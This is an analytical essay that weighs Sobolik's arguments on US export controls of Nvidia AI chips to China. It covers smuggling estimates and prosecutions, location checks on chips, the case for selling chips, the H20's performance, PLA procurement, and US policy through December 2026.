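The Taiwanese case is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Law360 reported the California arrest in *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. In *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, Faisal (2026) counted eleven people charged in four American cases between November 2025 and October 2026, two of whom had pleaded guilty. Only a small part of what prosecutors and journalists allege has therefore been proven in court. The plea deal indicates that the Hao Global chips did reach China, but they make up less than one percent of Epoch AI's list.

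The Financial Times reviewed sales contracts and found that at least $1 billion in advanced Nvidia chips had entered China after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. Several distributors were selling B200s, a Blackwell chip far better than the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). Some of these may be the same chips as in the Supermicro case, so the two amounts can't simply be added.

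Estimates of smuggling also leave out rented compute. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News finding that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. These chips may serve Chinese customers without entering China, in which case the estimates don't count them.

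### Sobolik's claims against this record

Sobolik is right that Chinese data centers depended on American chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies imported nearly $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the export restriction of April 2025. Nvidia's spokesman told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was "effectively out of the China data center market", leaving it to Huawei and others. But he was talking about new sales, and the chips Nvidia had already sold were still running.

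Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide from about a fifth to more than half of China's AI computing power. Whether China "relies" on them depends on where the true figure falls in that range, though losing even a fifth would be painful. Sobolik gave no figure of his own. Most of this evidence came out after he wrote, and it has strengthened his claim.

The prosecutions also support Sobolik's account of front companies and transshipment, although most of the allegations have yet to be proven. His claim that the Chinese Communist Party is the smuggler goes further than the evidence. The people in these cases are mostly traders, brokers and employees of hardware companies, working for profit. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so Beijing at least tolerates the trade, but that does not show that it runs the smuggling.

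Sobolik is mostly right about enforcement. CSIS also judged that Congress had given BIS far too little money for its job, and *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) says that in October 2026 US officials were reportedly pointing to gaps in Nvidia's own checks. The prosecutions show that enforcement has since become more active, though some of the chips at issue had left the supply chain more than a year earlier. Sobolik's claim that law firms routinely tell clients to break the law would need separate evidence. If DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, weak enforcement doesn't explain those models either. The location trackers that Sobolik wants on AI chips would only have shown that the H800s were with the customer who had lawfully bought them.

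Widespread smuggling doesn't by itself contradict Sobolik's view that the controls largely worked. Buyers in China pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips, which they wouldn't do if they could get enough good ones lawfully. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. If that is a third of what China has, China has only about a tenth of the world's total, smuggled chips included. This share supports Sobolik's view better than his count of data centers does, though it leaves out rented compute, and heavy American investment explains part of the gap with the United States.

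But the same median means that smuggling added about 50% to the computing power China bought lawfully or made itself. At the top of the range, smuggling more than doubled it, and a policy that let that much through would be hard to call "largely successful". Sobolik's claim of success, which requires smuggling to be modest, is hard to reconcile with his argument about dysprosium, which works only if Beijing would badly miss the chips.

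## Whether to tighten the controls or sell China more chips

Many of Sobolik's opponents accept that Chinese companies are short of American chips. They think causing the shortage is a mistake, because it gives the Chinese market to Huawei. So even if Sobolik is right about what the controls have achieved, he still has to show that withholding chips serves the United States better than selling them.

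### What Sobolik wants Washington to do

In the Hudson Institute memo, Sobolik asks the administration to restore export controls on the H20 "and other advanced chips". He considers computing power America's greatest advantage over China in AI, and thinks equipping an adversary is an elementary mistake. He also finds it telling that Nvidia, rather than national security professionals, pushed for the sales. Nvidia's motive is a reason to check its arguments, but they could still be right.

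To fight smuggling, he supports the Chip Security Act, a bill from Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton that would require location checks on AI chips within 180 days of its becoming law. The Institute for Progress also favors location checks and describes a method in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. This shows roughly which country the chip is in, which is enough to reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia has gone missing.

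Location checks can't reveal that a Chinese company is renting a chip that never left Malaysia. Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained about this practice at a hearing in December 2026 (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Sobolik thinks enforcement has been weak, so he also wants heavier penalties for companies that break the rules, including financial sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

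His most unusual proposal is to sanction DeepSeek. Primary sanctions would stop American companies from dealing with DeepSeek and with Baidu, another Chinese AI developer. Secondary sanctions would punish foreign companies, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz, for putting Chinese AI models in their cars. He cites the carmakers' plans, rather than R1's censorship, as the reason. Neither the Institute for Progress's five recommendations nor the letter to Lutnick that Sobolik signed included sanctions on DeepSeek.

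Sanctions would also work poorly against R1, because it is an open model that companies can run without paying DeepSeek or signing a contract. Sanctions would have more effect on DeepSeek's paid services and on companies that need help from its engineers.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang has made the best-known case for sales. According to Sobolik's article in The Dispatch, Huang told Trump that the controls had failed and that selling chips could keep Beijing dependent on outdated American technology. The dependence argument has some technical basis, because developers write software for particular chips and moving it from Nvidia's to Huawei's takes work. That gives them a reason to stay with Nvidia while they can still buy from it.

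Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, gave the Senate Banking Committee a more cautious version. He wrote that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. At the hearing, he said American companies should sell older generations around the world, according to IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first, let older compete* (2026). This is close to the "sliding scale" that Rhodium Group described after R1's release.

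The Trump administration has made a similar argument. According to Lawfare, it contends that the United States is better off selling chips to China, which brings in revenue for chipmakers and the Treasury, than leaving the market to Chinese suppliers.

Villasenor developed the argument about Huawei in Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). He expects a shortage of American chips to increase Huawei's sales and therefore its investment in better chips. He also notes that Huawei is strong in "edge" devices, such as phones, connected cars and factory equipment, which will share AI work with data centers. If American chips are only slightly better than Huawei's, countries that already use Huawei's devices may choose its data-center chips too. He wants American companies to sell China "highly capable (though not the most capable)" chips, so that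 Chinese companies have less reason to develop their own.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2026 that restrictions would make American companies less competitive and could cause the United States to lose the AI race.

Selling chips can slow Huawei only if Beijing lets Chinese companies choose Nvidia, and Beijing has tried to limit that choice. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that within weeks of Washington's reversal on the H20, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using it, especially for government work. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) noted further guidance against foreign chips and commitments by DeepSeek and Alibaba to run more of their models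 on domestic ones. Beijing evidently wants its own chip industry whether or not America sells. Sales might still slow that industry's growth, but probably by less than Huang and Villasenor hope.

### Sobolik's replies

Sobolik wrote in The Dispatch that there are "no fact-based national security arguments" for selling AI chips to China. He cited the remarks by Liang and Wang about chip shortages to counter Huang's claim that the controls had failed. Those remarks don't count against Villasenor's prediction that the shortages themselves will push China to build a stronger industry.

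Sobolik's argument about dysprosium contradicts his claim that no such case exists. He thinks China can't yet cut off the metal because it would lose American chips it needs. If so, China's dependence on those chips already protects the United States, and lawful sales might increase that protection. He could reply that smuggling creates the same dependence on a smaller scale, but he also wants to stop the smuggling.

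He also leaves out a reason the government gave for the H20 decision. Lutnick said resuming sales was part of negotiations with Beijing over rare-earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). In his article, Sobolik instead describes the decision as a favor to Nvidia. If Lutnick was telling the truth, restoring the ban could put American mineral supplies at risk. Sobolik does prepare for this problem in the memo by recommending long-term government contracts for American rare-earth producers. He also warns that several of his other proposals will be hard to carry out until the United States stops depending on China for these minerals.

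The letter to Lutnick of 28 July 2025 gives a better answer to the argument about revenue (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Its twenty signatories wrote that chips were scarce worldwide. Nvidia had reportedly sold all the Blackwell chips it could make until the last quarter of 2025, and the H20 used many of the same components and factories. If American customers will buy everything Nvidia can produce, sales to China add little revenue and leave fewer chips for American developers. But the scarcity argument doesn't apply to H20s that Nvidia had already made. Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion when the government restricted the H20 in April, which suggests that it couldn't easily sell those chips elsewhere.

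The signatories also warned that reversing one restriction would weaken the others, because the two dozen other countries that needed licenses for the H20 might ask for the same treatment.

Sobolik replied to Chilson by pointing to Nvidia's success. Huang had boasted in February 2026 that demand for computing was growing exponentially, so the controls did not seem to be hurting the company much. That is a good answer to Chilson's point about competitiveness, at least in the short term, but it has little bearing on the argument about the AI race, because Nvidia and Huawei can both grow at once.

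Sobolik also accused Chilson of assuming that national security and trade with adversaries never conflict. But opponents of the controls can accept that sales carry military risks and still think that a stronger Huawei would be worse.

### How powerful the H20 is at inference

Sobolik was wrong to call the H20 Nvidia's most powerful chip for inference. The letter he had signed two weeks earlier made a narrower claim, comparing the H20 only with the H100, and described Blackwell as Nvidia's latest line. In his reply to Chilson, Sobolik quoted Huang calling Blackwell "the king of inference today". The H200 is also well ahead of the H20, with 141 GB of memory read at 4.8 TB per second, according to Live in the Future. Lutnick was closer to the truth when he called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

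The claim about the H100 is better founded. The Institute for Progress found the H20 to be 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. The signatories of the letter to Lutnick relied on this finding, as did Moolenaar in the July letter that Sobolik cites (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Tim Fist, one of the three authors of the Institute's paper, also signed the letter to Lutnick. The two letters therefore don't independently confirm the finding.

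How the H20 compares with the chips China can make matters more for the policy. Huawei's 910C reportedly reaches about 60 percent of the H100's speed at inference, so an H20 would be about twice as fast as a 910C. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while Chinese technology companies had about 1.3 million H20s on order in April of that year. If all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, those orders would have provided about 13 times as much inference capacity as Huawei's output for the year.

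The same order looks less impressive for training. Each H20 has 15 percent of an H100's processing power, so 1.3 million H20s are equivalent to about 195,000 H100s, roughly the processing power of xAI's Memphis cluster. The Institute for Progress called the order more than six times the size of that cluster, but its comparison counts chips without adjusting for their processing power.

These numbers support Sobolik's main point. Huawei could not have replaced the H20s in 2025, so a ban would have left China with much less capacity to run models like R1. Neither Sobolik nor Villasenor offers a forecast that would settle whether Huawei could catch up in five or ten years.

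### Whether chips sold to civilians reach the PLA

Huang told CNN in July 2025 that China's military didn't need Nvidia's chips. Sobolik and his fellow signatories replied that they expected the PLA to use "the H20 and the AI models it supports". Days later, Sobolik writes, news broke that the PLA had tried to buy H20s.

He probably means a Business Insider report, summarized in Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*, which describes three requests for at least eight H20s to run the full version of R1. The number makes technical sense because R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 GB at one byte each, and a server with eight H20s has 768 GB of memory. A server with eight H100s has only 640 GB, too little to hold the whole model at that precision.

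A request doesn't show that a military unit received what it wanted, but later studies make the demand hard to dispute. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for the A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Some of the requests came before the controls, when such purchases were legal. Costello concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages but had not stopped the PLA from getting American chips.

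The quantities in these records are small. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months, and that some of the buyers had obscured ties to the military or intelligence services. Bloomberg reported that many military-linked universities and laboratories seeking H200s wanted relatively few. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* concluded from the numbers requested that the military relies at least partly on domestic chips. Nvidia's spokesman said that China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare".

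The PLA's small chip purchases are a weak argument for banning large sales, because a laboratory that needs eight chips can probably get them through an intermediary even if Washington bans every H20. Sobolik's case is stronger when it concerns the models that civilian companies build with American chips. McFaul and Bresnick of CSET reviewed thousands of PLA procurement documents and found requests for systems using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. One unit wanted DeepSeek's model for translation and flight-path analysis. Others wanted it for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, for a cyber-warfare training system and for propaganda.

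The PLA can benefit from American chips without owning any when a military contractor adapts a model that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia hardware and published. If less compute makes DeepSeek's models worse or later, the PLA's versions will be worse or later too. But controls can't withdraw a model that DeepSeek has already published, and the PLA can use open models from other countries. McFaul and Bresnick favor tighter restrictions, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from the documents how widely the PLA uses American chips, and that many tenders require domestic technology. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records and could not establish whether the PLA had built all the systems they described.

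The evidence supports Sobolik's view, over Huang's, that the PLA wants American chips and uses models trained on them. But it doesn't show how much military strength China would lose under a ban, and Washington would need to know that to weigh the loss against the risk of helping Huawei.

### US policy from April 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Decision in Washington | Relation to Sobolik's proposals |
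|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government requires licenses for the H20 | The restriction he later asked it to restore |
| July 2025 | Officials promise to grant those licenses | The opposite |
| August 2025 | Trump confirms H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue | The opposite |
| December 2025 | The administration opens a route to licenses for the H200 | A further step away |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts rented computing power | Closes a gap that his memo barely touches |
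| December 2026 | Congress prepares to add three chip bills to the annual defense bill | Partial agreement |

Brookings describes the April 2025 restriction as a response to DeepSeek's model. If so, officials drew much the same lesson from R1 as Sobolik did. The government's stated concern was that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Sobolik adopts this argument in The Dispatch, noting that the Pentagon used supercomputers to develop the bombs it dropped on Iran's nuclear sites.

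In August 2025 Sobolik suggested that Beijing was criticizing the H20 to get something better, and warned that Trump might approve a modified Blackwell chip. Four months later the administration agreed to license the H200. This fits his warning that one concession would lead to another, although it doesn't prove that Beijing's complaints were a tactic. The H200 has the same processing power as the H800, which DeepSeek used for V3 and Washington banned in October 2023, but it has faster links and more memory.

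Congress resisted, and in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to adversaries. The Senate version would ban sales of the most capable chips to adversaries and require 30 days' notice to Congress before the Commerce Department could license other advanced ones, according to FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It would also speed up exports to allies, which partly answers the worry about losing foreign markets to Huawei. By July, lawmakers had moved to add three measures on chip exports to the defense bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

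In November, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that Congress was more likely to act after reports that Huang had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026)). Huang told the Senate committee that he had not believed she was an agent and had never given her confidential information. The reports added urgency, but the bills already had wide support, so they can't be the main reason for that support.

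At the December hearing, Huang conceded that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips "are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), which helps the case for location checks. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. In his written statement, he said Nvidia had developed its own technology to help detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone.

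Scott endorsed the chip measures the same day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December, before the final text of the defense bill had appeared, that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but it would still let the administration license the H200 case by case, and presumably the weaker H20 as well. Even if Congress passes it, China could lawfully get better chips than the one Sobolik wanted to ban in 2025.
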